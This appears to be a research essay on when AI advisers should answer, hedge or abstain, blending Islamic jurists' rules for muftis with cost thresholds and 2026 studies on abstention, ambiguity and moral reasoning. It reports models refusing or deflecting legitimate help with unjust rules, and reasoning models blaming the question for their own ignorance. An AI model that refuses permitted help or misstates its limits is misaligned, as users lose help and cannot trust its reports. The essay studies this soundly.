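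Some exams apply the same rule through their marking. A right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. The expected score for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds λ/(1+λ). The harms can be converted to these marks by measuring them relative to withholding. A right answer then saves A, and a wrong one does an extra harm of E − A. Dividing both by A gives marks of +1 and −λ, where λ = E/A − 1. Developers can use these marks as rewards and penalties in training.

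| E | A | λ | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The drop from 0.9 to 0.5 matches the jurists' rule about the only available mufti. A mufti may stay silent when a qualified colleague is nearby because the questioner loses little, but without a colleague the questioner loses much more, so the mufti has to accept a larger risk of error. According to the annotator on Sefaria, the medieval commentator Rabbenu Nissim made a similar exception in Jewish law, holding that a sage should not rule before he is forty unless nobody of equal standing lives in his city.

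The connection is closer if A depends on what the questioner does next. Suppose the model declines and she asks someone else, who is right with probability r. Her expected harm is then (1 − r) × E. If that is the whole of A, the rule reduces to p > r, so the model should answer if it is more likely to be right than whoever she would ask instead. In the example, A is 1 if the wife can ask a scholar who is right nine times in ten, and 5 if her only alternative is right half the time, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

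This is also roughly Maimonides' position. An unqualified student has a low p and should keep quiet, but a qualified sage, whose p is high, may do so only if someone else's p is also high. Any delay in reaching that second adviser adds to A and lowers the threshold further. The wife needs an answer tonight, so a scholar who can't see her until next month is less useful to her than his learning would suggest.

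### Where the rule needs adjusting

The rule treats all wrong answers as equally bad, but in high-stakes cases they often aren't. Suppose someone asks whether to end a parent's treatment. Wrongly advising them to continue prolongs the parent's suffering, but the family can reconsider the next day, whereas the result of wrongly advising them to stop can't be undone. A developer might score the harm of wrongly advising them to continue at 10, wrongly advising them to stop at 50, and withholding a verdict at 2. The model should then advise continuing only if it is more than 80% sure that this is right, and advise stopping only if it is more than 96% sure. Otherwise it should withhold a verdict. Withholding also favors continuing, because treatment usually goes on while the family looks for advice.

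The last row of the table is harder to accept. If having no answer is as bad as having a wrong one, the threshold is zero and the model should answer even when it is guessing. That seems right for someone who has to choose a road out of a burning valley. But al-Nawawi tells a mufti who doesn't know the preferred view to hold back, and in that passage he makes no exception for a mufti with no colleague. Presumably he thought that speaking for God without knowledge was wrong in itself. In the formula, this would add a fixed amount to E, however desperate the questioner is. A secular adviser has a weaker reason of the same kind, since a guess that looks like a verdict misleads the person even when it is correct.

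The rule also assumes that the model's p is known. But developers have to estimate it, and a bad estimate can do as much damage as a bad threshold.

### Models that withhold help with unjust rules

Some abstentions have nothing to do with a low p. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested what models do when a user wants help getting around a rule that doesn't deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule that an employer changed retroactively. In some cases, the body that made the rule had no right to make it, or the rule was bad. In others, someone applied a sound rule unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. They also included control cases in which the rule was just and the model ought to refuse.

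They combined these situations with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords, and had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 requests in the informal voice of a person asking for help. Automated checks removed any case in which a reasonable person could plausibly defend the rule, or in which the user's method, such as forgery, gave the model a separate reason to refuse. Another check flagged requests that called for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, but didn't remove them.

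The team put the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families. GPT-5.4 then sorted the replies without being told which model had written them. A reply counted as help only if the user could act on it. The others were either flat refusals or deflections, which offered sympathy, general information or another route but left the user unable to do what they had asked about. Two people checked 200 of these judgements and agreed closely with them.

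When the rule didn't deserve obedience, the models failed to help 75.4% of the time. They distinguished these cases from the control cases to some extent, helping in 24.6% of them compared with 4.2% of the controls. Some cases called for dangerous knowledge, which explains part of the result but not most of it, since the models still failed to help in 59.6% of the cases that didn't.

Many of the models declined to help after discussing what was wrong with the rule. By GPT-5.4's count, the models discussed whether the defect undermined the rule in 57.5% of the cases with bad rules, and more than half of the replies that gave no help included such a discussion. The human reviewers thought GPT-5.4 overcounted, so the true figures are probably lower. The count also includes replies that concluded the rule still stood. Even so, many of these models seem to have recognized the problem and withheld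 help anyway.

That makes them different from Malik, who said that he didn't know. Most of these are refusals rather than abstentions from ignorance, because more knowledge wouldn't change the reply, and a better estimate of p wouldn't prevent them. Al-Nawawi quotes the early scholar Sufyan on this kind of caution. Sufyan said that real knowledge lies in a concession from a reliable person, because "as for strictness, everyone is good at it."

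Making models more willing to help in general doesn't solve the problem. Grok-4 helped most often, in 58% of the cases with bad rules, but it also helped users evade a third of the just ones. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of the bad rules, and letting the full-size model reason before it replied made no real difference. The Gemini and Claude models best accounted for whether the rule was legitimate, but none of the 18 configurations often helped users evade bad rules while rarely helping them evade just ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

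The 75% figure doesn't measure harm, because the requests were invented and nobody lost a home or a job over a reply. Pattison and colleagues also counted deflections as failures, though some deflections are good advice. A tenant may be better off with the address of a legal aid office than with a trick for evading the landlord. In about 70% of the replies that gave no help, GPT-5.4 recorded that the model had cited a separate harm, such as legal trouble for the user, although the team suspects it did so too readily. The study is therefore good evidence that models often withhold help, but weaker evidence of how much people lose as a result.

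Pattison and colleagues also describe a loss that no single user would notice. People used to trade advice about unfair rules on public forums, where others could find it later. If they now ask a chatbot in private and it declines, the public archive stops growing. Abu Hanifa feared something similar. Because of this loss, A should include more than the harm to the person who asked.

### Who sets the costs

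Ruggieri and Pugnana note that the cost of abstention is hard to define and depends heavily on context. For a bank that screens loans, the costs of abstaining and of answering wrongly are both at least partly financial. Nobody can put a price on living in what one believes to be sin, or on ending a parent's treatment a month too early.

The rule needs only the ratio of the two harms, though, not a price. A developer can ask people how many questioners they would leave without an answer to spare one a wrong answer. Someone who says ten has chosen a threshold of 0.9. Some philosophers would object that certain harms can't be compared at all, but a model has to either answer or not, and any threshold implies a ratio. A developer who lets a model answer only when it is at least 95% sure is treating one wrong answer as being as bad as twenty withheld ones, even if nobody at the company has thought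 of it that way.

Developers can avoid stating a ratio by fixing a target instead. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe systems that answer as many questions as possible within a set error rate, and others that make as few errors as possible while answering a set share. Either way the system usually ends up with a confidence threshold, so the ratio is still there, only harder to see. When GPT-5 almost never abstained on questions of Islamic law, despite its many errors, it behaved as if silence were about as bad as error. (It may also have been unable to tell which of its answers were the bad ones.)

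Developers are badly placed to choose the ratio alone, because they face the same problem as Abu Hanifa and lack his conscience. A wrong answer about a divorce can bring a lawsuit or a scandal, while a withheld answer does the company very little harm, since the user just closes the window. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore set E too high and A too low. Commercial pressure can also push the other way, because users may prefer a model that always answers, but neither pressure has much to do with what the wife loses.

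The woman asking about her marriage knows things that the developer doesn't, especially whether she has anyone else to ask. A mufti usually knew whether his town had another mufti, but a model has to find out from her. If she says there is nobody, the model should lower its threshold for answering, and there is little risk in believing her. Letting her set E would be riskier, because she may badly want to hear that the marriage is valid and play down the chance that it isn't. Her husband also has to live with the answer, and he isn't in the conversation. The same problems arise when a son asks about his father's treatment.

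It makes more sense to ask people who share the questioner's religion, both scholars and laypeople, how serious a religious error is. Scholars might give more weight to a false ruling, and laypeople to a night without an answer. They don't have to agree exactly. If the ratios they give range from five to twenty, the threshold lies between 0.8 and 0.95. At any of these ratios, a model that is 97% sure can answer and one that is 60% sure should hold back. The choice of ratio matters only when the model's confidence falls within the threshold range, and for those cases the developer should say publicly which ratio it chose.

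## Telling missing knowledge from real disagreement

A rule that lets a model answer when p, its chance of being right, is high enough assumes that a right answer exists. There is a right answer about the year al-Nawawi died. It is less clear that there is one for the wife asking about her marriage, because qualified muftis would judge the same reply differently. For her, p could mean the chance that the reply matches Hanafi doctrine, the share of qualified muftis who would agree with it, or the chance that it is what God requires. A reply could be almost certain to match Hanafi doctrine even if only half the muftis would agree with it.

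Training a model on more law would make it better at predicting what each mufti would say, but the muftis would still disagree. So a developer needs to know why the model has no answer before deciding what the model should do.

### Four reasons for having no answer

| Reason | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks knowledge | It doesn't know what the Hanafi school holds about written divorce | The answer is in a book, and the model gets it right once it has the book |
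| The question lacks facts | The wife hasn't said whether her husband intended a divorce | Competent advisers ask for the same fact and can answer once they have it |
| The authorities disagree | Birmingham generally counts three divorces, Islamweb one unless the husband specifically intended three | With the facts fixed, each authority gives a firm answer, and the answers differ |
| The norms conflict | A son must spare his father pain and also respect his father's wish to continue treatment | With the facts and the authority fixed, two accepted norms point different ways and no accepted rule ranks them |

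A developer can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time, first giving the model the relevant book, then adding the missing facts, then naming the authority whose view the questioner wants. If the question is still open after that, the norms probably conflict.

Human experts can help separate missing facts from real disagreement. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a procedure by Chen and Zhang that measures how unsure each rater is about a case, often because they lack context, separately from how much the raters differ. If every mufti hesitates over the wife's question, she has probably left something out, whereas if each is sure but their answers conflict, the disagreement is real.

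The same words can also raise different problems depending on who is asking. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, imagines two candidates for a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, while student B has an average of 8.7 and severe need. Both choices are compatible with these facts. Venugopal argues that in such cases no reply can follow strictly from the facts, avoid favouring one answer without justification, and still pick a winner. A reply that picks one has added a criterion of its own. One such criterion scores each student as

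α × grades + (1 − α) × need,

where α is the weight on grades, from 0 to 1. The question doesn't give α. If an administrator asks and the fund has written rules, then α is a missing fact and the model can ask for it. But if the trustees are still writing the rules, there is nothing to look up, and merit and need really do conflict.

An open question isn't necessarily evenly balanced, though. Suppose that, on a common scale, Student A scores 0.95 for grades and 0.5 for need, while Student B scores 0.87 and 1. Student A then wins only if α, the weight on grades, is above about 0.86. A different scale would move that cut-off, but on this one a model that called the candidates evenly matched would mislead the trustees.

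### How well models identify the reason

In *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions. Some had a definite answer that was hard to reach without outside help, and others were ambiguous, lacked information or had no single answer. The models could answer, report that the question was at fault, or report that the question was beyond them. Ren and colleagues scored the two kinds of report from 0 to 100, based on the share of relevant cases a model caught and the share of its reports that were correct.

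Models were generally better at spotting a faulty question than at recognising their own limits. On questions that called mainly for knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for spotting faulty questions and 29 for recognising its own limits. Training a model to reason at length could make this worse. On mathematics, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B answered slightly more questions correctly than the ordinary version, but its score for recognising its own limits fell from 85 to zero. Ren and colleagues suspect that such models learn to treat every sound question as one they can solve, so they attribute their failures to the question. Training on rewritten maths problems made two small models better at distinguishing faulty questions from their own limits without making their answers less accurate.

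This habit would be particularly misleading in the wife's case. If a model had never learned the Hanafi rule, its reply might be that scholars differ, which is true but hides its lack of information about their positions. The test would also miss some of these mistakes, because its label for a faulty question covers both missing facts and questions without a single objective answer.

A model can also miss real disagreement because it doesn't know all the positions. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the number of correct answers a question allows from the number a particular model can produce. Even the strongest model it tested fell well short of the full range. A model that knows only the Hanafi position will find no disagreement, so its consistency is weak evidence that jurists agree.

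A single confidence score doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from real disagreement. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports tests of 16 scoring methods on 539 questions, each written in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several valid answers, and one with essential context missing. The scores made the models look less sure when several answers were valid and more sure when context was missing. A developer relying on such a score could therefore hold back a sound report of a dispute and release a verdict that depended on a missing fact, such as the husband's intention.

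Recognising the problem may not change what a model does. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models could often identify ambiguous questions when prompted to judge them, but rarely asked for clarification when answering them. The Claude models did so most often, but for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions.

### Formal irresolution

Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (July 2026), argue that a legal system should be able to report that the law gives no determinate answer, an ability they call formal irresolution. They examine three treaties on genetic resources from the sea: the Convention on Biological Diversity, its Nagoya Protocol, and the agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (the BBNJ Agreement). The treaties overlap and use inconsistent terms.

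Nanda and colleagues argue that when treaties place incompatible requirements on the same activity, the law itself is indeterminate, and no amount of training data will change that. Most work on abstention instead treats uncertainty as a gap in the model's knowledge that more data could fill. Drafters often leave legal wording open deliberately so it can fit different circumstances. A model that settles on one reading is therefore making a choice that belongs to human legal actors, and a fluent answer hides that choice. Small island states and Indigenous communities often lack the lawyers to notice it, so they may never learn of a reading that would have helped them.

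Nanda and colleagues want advisory AI systems to produce three types of output. If the legal provisions clearly support one conclusion, the system should give a definite answer. If they impose different requirements, it should set out the competing obligations and mark the law as contested. If the system may have missed something relevant, it should label its answer incomplete.

Their example calls for all three. Guided by an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge, a research consortium collects marine genetic resources from a coastal state's waters and from the area beyond. It puts the genetic sequences in open databases, and a company later uses them to develop a product.

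- **Determinate answer:** States that are party to the BBNJ Agreement must notify its clearing-house before collection. They must also ensure that the resources and sequence data in use go into publicly accessible repositories. No other treaty in the set competes with these duties.
- **Competing obligations:** Under the Nagoya Protocol, communities must share in the benefits from their traditional knowledge. But the protocol doesn't cover knowledge about resources from beyond national waters, and the BBNJ Agreement leaves its own relation to the protocol's rule unresolved.
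- **Incompleteness:** The system flags any provision that its sources refer to but that it didn't retrieve. It presents its results as a list of what it found rather than a full account of the law.

Experts annotated 377 provisions from the treaties, coding each as a relation between two parties, such as a duty that one owes to another. A program can then detect conflicts by looking for a state that has different duties under different treaties. Four language models searched this collection for the provisions relevant to 15 legal questions. About 77% of the provisions the best model returned were relevant (precision 0.77), but it found only 53% of the relevant ones (recall 0.53).

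### Whether the law or the model is at fault

Those retrieval figures are evidence of missing knowledge rather than indeterminate law. Experts had identified the treaty provisions that the model missed, so a better search could raise its recall.

The low recall is also a problem for the proposal, because a system has to find both sides of a conflict to report it. If it found each provision with probability 0.53, independently of the others, it would find both halves of a conflicting pair only 28% of the time. When it found only one half, it might present that half as settled law. The real figure could differ, but the misses were concentrated among conditional duties spread across the treaties, where conflicts are most likely. Missing a provision that determines which of the others prevails could also make settled law look contested. The warning about incompleteness therefore applies to the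 other two types of output as well. Nanda and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a worked scenario, so it isn't yet known how often a system would choose the right type.

A model can sometimes find a safe course even when it can't settle the question of law. In the example, the treaties leave it unclear what the community can claim, but the company can satisfy either reading by sharing its profits with the community. The husband has a partly similar option. If he declares during the waiting period that he is taking his wife back, he saves the marriage if the messages counted as one divorce and does no harm if they counted as none, but it doesn't help if they counted as three.

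A more basic reply is that resolving such conflicts is a jurist's job. A judge can't just give the parties a list of competing obligations. Nanda and colleagues concede in their conclusion that people subject to international law still have to derive consistent results from inconsistent rules. They argue that this work belongs to human legal actors and should remain visible.

That answer suits a ministry with its own lawyers better than it suits the wife. If the model gives her two readings and stops, she has to resolve a dispute that divides trained muftis. The small states in the treaty example have a similar problem, because a government that can't afford a specialist to check an answer will also struggle to choose between competing answers. Al-Nawawi denied that "there is a difference of opinion" is an answer. He let some muftis choose between their school's positions and told others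 only to report them. Under his scheme, whether an adviser may resolve a conflict depends on the adviser's competence as well as on the state of the law.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, acknowledge that people and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time, and that a model often has to do the same to be useful. But they see three differences when a model does it: it applies the same reading to a huge number of questions, users tend to take its polished reply as final, and nobody can appeal its reading as they could a court ruling with published reasons. If the model names the reading it has chosen and the main alternative, the user can at least question the choice. The problem of scale remains, because millions of people would still see the same reading first.

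### Definitive and presumptive evidence

Muslim jurists had their own way to mark which disagreements were legitimate. As Ahmad explains, classical legal theory separates definitive evidence (*qati*), which leaves no reasonable doubt, from presumptive evidence (*zanni*), which makes a conclusion only probable. One text can supply both. For example, the Quran sets a divorced woman's waiting period at three *quru'*. The text and the number are certain, but *quru'* can mean either menstrual periods, as Hanafi jurists read it, or the intervals between them, as Shafi'i jurists do.

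Developers can use this to check a model's answers. If a model tells the wife that the waiting period is two *quru'*, it has made a mistake that no school will defend. If it follows either reading of the word, it has taken a side in a dispute that jurists regard as legitimate. Al-Isfarayini drew a similar distinction in his rule on when a mufti must pay for damage.

The distinction is about evidence, however, so the law may still have an answer when the evidence is only presumptive. Jurists disagreed about whether every qualified jurist is right on such questions, or only one is right and God excuses the others. On the second view, the wife's question has a true answer that nobody can prove, which is different from the indeterminacy Nanda and colleagues describe. On either view, a careful adviser would avoid claiming certainty.

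Ahmad worries that chatbots blur these differences, because gaps in the training data can look like a dispute between jurists.

### Who gets the kidney

Many moral questions have no authoritative text that could settle the correct answer, so researchers often compare models with people instead. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 62 people could choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 votes (about 30%). A second group of 60 had to pick a patient.

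People also flipped the coin when the patients didn't seem equal. When forced to choose, they gave 83% of their votes to the more popular patient in each pair. In the group that could flip a coin, that patient's share was 89% if the flips are ignored and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. Neither figure matches the 83% from the forced choice. McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred the coin when it was available. In a larger survey, no single explanation fitted everyone. Some people seemed to hesitate when the patients were alike, and others when both had strong claims.

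Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put similar choices to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model went through 14 pairs of patients 60 times. In nine pairs the patients differed in one respect, and in the other five they differed in several, which forced a trade-off. Without the option of a coin flip, people chose the less popular patient in 17% of their responses, while the models in the comparison did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs.

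The models rarely chose a coin flip when the researchers added it as an option. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still far less often than people did. Changing the wording of the option made little difference overall. The models rarely chose the statements that replaced the coin flip, which said that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the two were too similar, or that the model needed more information. In a separate set of cases, the models agreed with people when one patient was clearly the better choice, but often went against the majority when people were divided.

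### Learning how often to hesitate, but not when

Dickerson and colleagues then tried to teach models to hesitate by example. They used the larger survey by McElfresh and colleagues, in which 132 people each judged 40 pairs with the coin available. They fine-tuned four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on each person's first 30 decisions (3,960 in all) and kept the last ten for testing.

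After training, the models predicted people's choices better. The best, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 45% to 66% accuracy, about as accurate as simple statistical models trained on the same data. None of the four models had used the coin before training, and afterwards they used it in a substantial share of their answers. But more than 60% of their coin flips were on cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

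These figures may be only a little better than chance. If people in the larger survey flipped the coin about as often as in the smaller one, then 70% of the time that a model flipped at random, it would do so on a case that people had decided. A model can learn how often people hesitate overall without learning what makes a case hard. To learn when to hesitate, it has to connect hesitation with something about the patients or the person judging them.

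The training data made that difficult because each example recorded one person's decision without identifying the person, so two people who saw the same pair could have produced contradictory examples. When Dickerson and colleagues fitted small statistical models to individuals, using 20 of each person's decisions to predict the other 20, accuracy with the coin available rose to between 71% and 76%. The tests weren't identical, but this suggests that people have individual patterns of hesitation. Language models given the same 20 decisions as examples in the prompt mostly improved little, and some got worse.

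An advisory model that hesitates over the wrong questions does harm both by withholding answers it could safely give and by giving verdicts where it should hold back, even though its overall rate of abstention looks sensible. Copying people more exactly wouldn't necessarily fix this. Someone who flips a coin to avoid playing God may know which patient has the stronger claim, and a son who asks about his father's treatment needs to hear how strong each patient's claim is.

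### What could stand in for a correct answer

A developer needs a standard for training or testing an adviser. One option is to judge whether its answers are true relative to a named school or jurisdiction. "The Hanafi school counts this as three divorces" is true or false whatever anyone thinks of Hanafi law, and specialists can check it. This turns a disagreement between authorities into two easier questions: whether the model knows each school's position, and which school the couple follow. Ahmad recommends that chatbots label the school for similar reasons.

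Scholars within a school disagree among themselves, which is why al-Nawawi warned against relying on one or two books. The wife also can't learn from a school's label on an answer whether she ought to follow that school. The son has even less guidance, because the law where his father is being treated may settle what the doctors are allowed to do, but not what he should ask them to do.

Another option is to teach the model the distribution of human judgements, for example that 70% of people would choose one course and 30% the other. This is a reasonable way to measure how contested a question is, but the result depends heavily on whom the researchers ask. Dickerson and colleagues note that their human data come mainly from Western, educated and rich societies. The result also depends on which options people have, as the coin showed.

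The wording of the question matters too. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime, asking whether it is right to report the offender, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would. The models nearly always judged reporting to be right, but predicted that people would report much less often when the offender was a friend or relative. The models' own decisions were closer to what they had judged right. These results are mostly models' answers, not observations of people, but they illustrate a choice developers face. A model trained on what people do could learn to excuse whatever is common, while one trained on what people call right could give advice that few would follow.

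The remaining option is to have experts review the reasoning instead of the verdict. Two philosophers who disagree about ending treatment might still agree that a good answer must consider the father's wishes, his pain and his chance of recovery. Expert review therefore suits conflicts between norms better than checking answers against a single correct verdict. It can also help determine how much a model needs to abstain, because a model that weighs considerations as well as an expert has less reason to.

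### Whether models reason well about morality

MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, uses this kind of review. Philosophers wrote lists of criteria for moral dilemmas, and an automated judge checks whether a model's analysis meets each one. The scores suggested that even strong models reasoned rather poorly. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that problems with the test explain much of this result.

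Three leading models were first given the philosophers' task of writing criteria for 100 dilemmas. Their lists covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the philosophers had included, while their ordinary analyses had covered only about 70%. So the models could identify many considerations that they left out when asked for an analysis.

Zhu and Lazar also checked the philosophers' criteria against MoReBench's requirement that each criterion be general enough for most good answers to meet. GPT-5.4 proposed changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them. Together they rewrote 44% of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

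Rewording the test raised scores by 18 points, which suggests that the original scores understated the models' ability. It also shows how much this standard depends on the people or models that write it. GPT-5.4 helped rewrite the test before taking it, although every other model gained a similar amount. After the rewrite, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test barely distinguishes between them.

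Points raised only by the models also outnumbered points raised only by the philosophers by more than two to one. Most of the difference was in practical wisdom and framing, such as suggesting next steps or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The two sides were about even on consequences, harms and benefits.

A model can list considerations without weighing them. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method doesn't establish whether a model's final recommendation follows from its analysis. The kidney study gives some reason to doubt that it does, at least for older models. Both DeepSeek models consistently favoured the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking, while people sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

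If models do come to weigh considerations as well as philosophers, they will have less reason to claim ignorance on moral questions, though philosophers would still disagree. Suppose the son fully describes his father's condition and wishes, and ten competent advisers would split six to four over what he should do. A model as good as any of them could tell him which course it favours and why, but it would have no better claim than they would to have settled the question.

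## Choosing between a verdict, a conditional answer, a hedge and silence

Once an adviser has worked out what it knows and why a question is still open, it has to decide what to write. Al-Nawawi covers this in practical detail. The mufti he describes often wrote the answer on the questioner's sheet of paper, which the questioner took away, so an ambiguous line could do damage long after the mufti had forgotten it.

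### The forms a mufti could use

*The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* recommends, by default, a short, clear verdict in words a layperson can follow. Al-Mawardi thought the mufti should simply write "permissible" or "not permissible". A judge named Abu Hamid once received a question that ended "Is it permissible or not?" He wrote "No", followed by a brief pious formula.

That works only when the question has a single answer. If the ruling depends on a detail missing from the written question, al-Nawawi considers it a mistake to answer without qualification. If the questioner is present, it is best and safest to ask for the detail, write it down and then answer. A mufti who already knows which case applies may answer that case alone and add "this is how it is if the case is such and such". He may also give a ruling for each possible case, and should do so if he can't find the questioner.

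Some Maliki jurists disliked that last method and called it "teaching immoral people". They presumably worried that a man who reads that his words ended his marriage only if he meant them to would know which intention to claim. The mufti can reduce this risk by asking for the facts before the questioner learns what depends on them.

Conditions matter most when an answer could lead to someone's death. If someone reports that a man called prayer a game, a mufti should write that, if there is proof, the ruler should ask the man to repent, and then explain what follows if he does or doesn't. He should not rush to write that the man must be killed. If the words were ambiguous, someone should ask the speaker what he meant, and the mufti should give a ruling for each meaning. An AI model asked to judge someone from three angry text messages should similarly make its answer depend on what can be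 proven and what the sender meant.

But a mufti doesn't have to list every condition. When he divides an inheritance, he doesn't need to add that an heir who killed the deceased gets nothing, because people take that for granted. He does have to say whether a "brother" shares both parents with the deceased or only one. A model could follow the same principle and state a condition only if it would change the verdict and often varies among the people who ask the question. The wife needs to hear that her husband's intention may matter, but she probably doesn't need to hear what would follow if someone else had used his phone.

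If a paper contains several questions, a mufti may also answer some and write that the rest need further investigation. If he doesn't understand a question and the questioner is absent, he can write that he needs more explanation, though one jurist preferred to write nothing.

### Why "there is a difference of opinion" is not an answer

Al-Nawawi forbids a mufti to answer "there is a difference of opinion" or "there are two opinions", because the questioner wants something to act on. He says the mufti must firmly state the preferred view or, if he doesn't know it, withhold an answer, as several senior companions of Muhammad did when people asked about a man who breaks an oath out of forgetfulness.

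So al-Nawawi prefers silence to this kind of hedge. A hedge gives the questioner some information, but a wife who hears that scholars differ may take it as permission to do what she already wanted. If she gets no answer, she knows that she still has to ask someone.

One objection is that a general-purpose model serves people of every school and none, and nobody has authorized it to prefer one. Al-Nawawi's mufti wrote the name of his school after his own, so the questioner knew whose preferred view he was getting. Developers are also wary of acting as moral judges. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models follow a chain of command. Deciding which instructions they obey by the company's own view of what is good for society would put OpenAI "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about instructions, not marriage advice,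 but a model that told every Muslim couple which school was right would raise much the same worry.

The model can avoid most of this difficulty by asking, "Which school do you follow, or whose rulings does your family usually accept?" Once it knows, it can give a firm answer without ranking the schools. For a question about state law, it can ask where the person lives.

There is some evidence that models give better advice when told about the user. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 140 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to expose a colleague who takes credit for other people's work. The user pushed back once after each system's first reply. Two other models then scored the replies against Islamic texts, from −1 (harmful company) to +1 (excellent company). When the user identified as a practising Muslim, the score after the pushback rose from 0.28 to 0.73 for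 GPT-5.5 and from 0.23 to 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For seven of the eight systems, this one fact helped more than a page of further guidance did. The exception was Ansari, an assistant built for Muslims, which already treated its users as Muslim.

Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because advice that takes the user's faith into account will do better when judged against religious texts. Scholars have not yet reviewed the scenarios. The result also supports asking about the user's school only indirectly, because a religion is less specific than a school.

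Some questioners, though, can't say which school of Islamic law they follow. Al-Nawawi reports a dispute over whether laypeople belong to a school at all, and a fear that people free to choose among schools will pick the most lenient rulings from each. A model should therefore ask which school a person follows before telling them what each school holds.

A wife who follows no school is roughly in the position of someone with two conflicting fatwas. Jurists held five views on what such a person should do: take the stricter ruling, take the more lenient one, follow the more learned and careful mufti, ask another mufti and follow the ruling he supports, or choose freely. Al-Nawawi thought free choice the strongest view. Ibn al-Salah wanted the questioner to look for the more reliable mufti, then ask another, and if that failed, treat the act as forbidden. A model could tell the wife what two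 authorities hold and how jurists advise a layperson to choose between them. That is better than only reporting that the authorities disagree, because it gives her something she can do. But the jurists' advice on choosing also conflicts. Al-Nawawi's rule would let her go on living as a wife, while Ibn al-Salah's last resort would keep her away from her husband.

A developer could instead let the model choose which view to prefer, but then any bias it has will determine the answer. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* compares GPT-4o's answers with fourteen human fatwas on whether Muslims may practise yoga. The model got six right and eight wrong, and leaned systematically towards permission. Muftis disagree about yoga, so some of the eight may reflect that dispute more than a mistake, and GPT-4o is an old model. But a consistent lean towards permission is a serious fault in an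 adviser whose users often hope to hear that something is allowed.

### What developers ask of their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. The new version has five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these, honesty, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and another, supporting human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

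It isn't obvious what these values imply for the wife. She needs to know that scholars disagree in order to choose well, but she can't act if the model tells her only that. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that revisions in August had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The guidance on premises would help with a user who assumes that a text message can never count as a divorce.

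The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec contained a rule on professional advice, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* as "Provide information without giving regulated advice". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the October 2026 text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, so the older rule is probably still a fair guide to the company's approach.

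A conditional answer is hard to classify as either information or advice. "If he intended one divorce, these scholars count one" is information, but once the wife supplies her husband's intention, it becomes a verdict on her marriage. Distinguishing information from advice may therefore do more for the developer than for her. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its three aims. That harm falls on the company rather than on her, and counting it favours hedges.

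Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the 2026 text is that in many of its added examples, several reasons each lead to the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when a case is difficult. If he is right, a worked example about a disputed divorce would be more useful than another statement of principle.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. In it, Anthropic says it wants Claude to show judgement, nuance and sensitivity in real decisions, including under moral uncertainty, and that it may issue separate guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. According to an essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the constitution prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, meaning that Claude should present the different perspectives in a balanced way instead of advocating one.

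Reticence makes sense when a voter asks about assisted dying. It is less suitable when a son asks about his father, who is on a ventilator, because the son has to tell the doctors something. The same subject can be a political controversy for one user and a private decision for another, and a rule that sorts questions by subject will treat both users alike.

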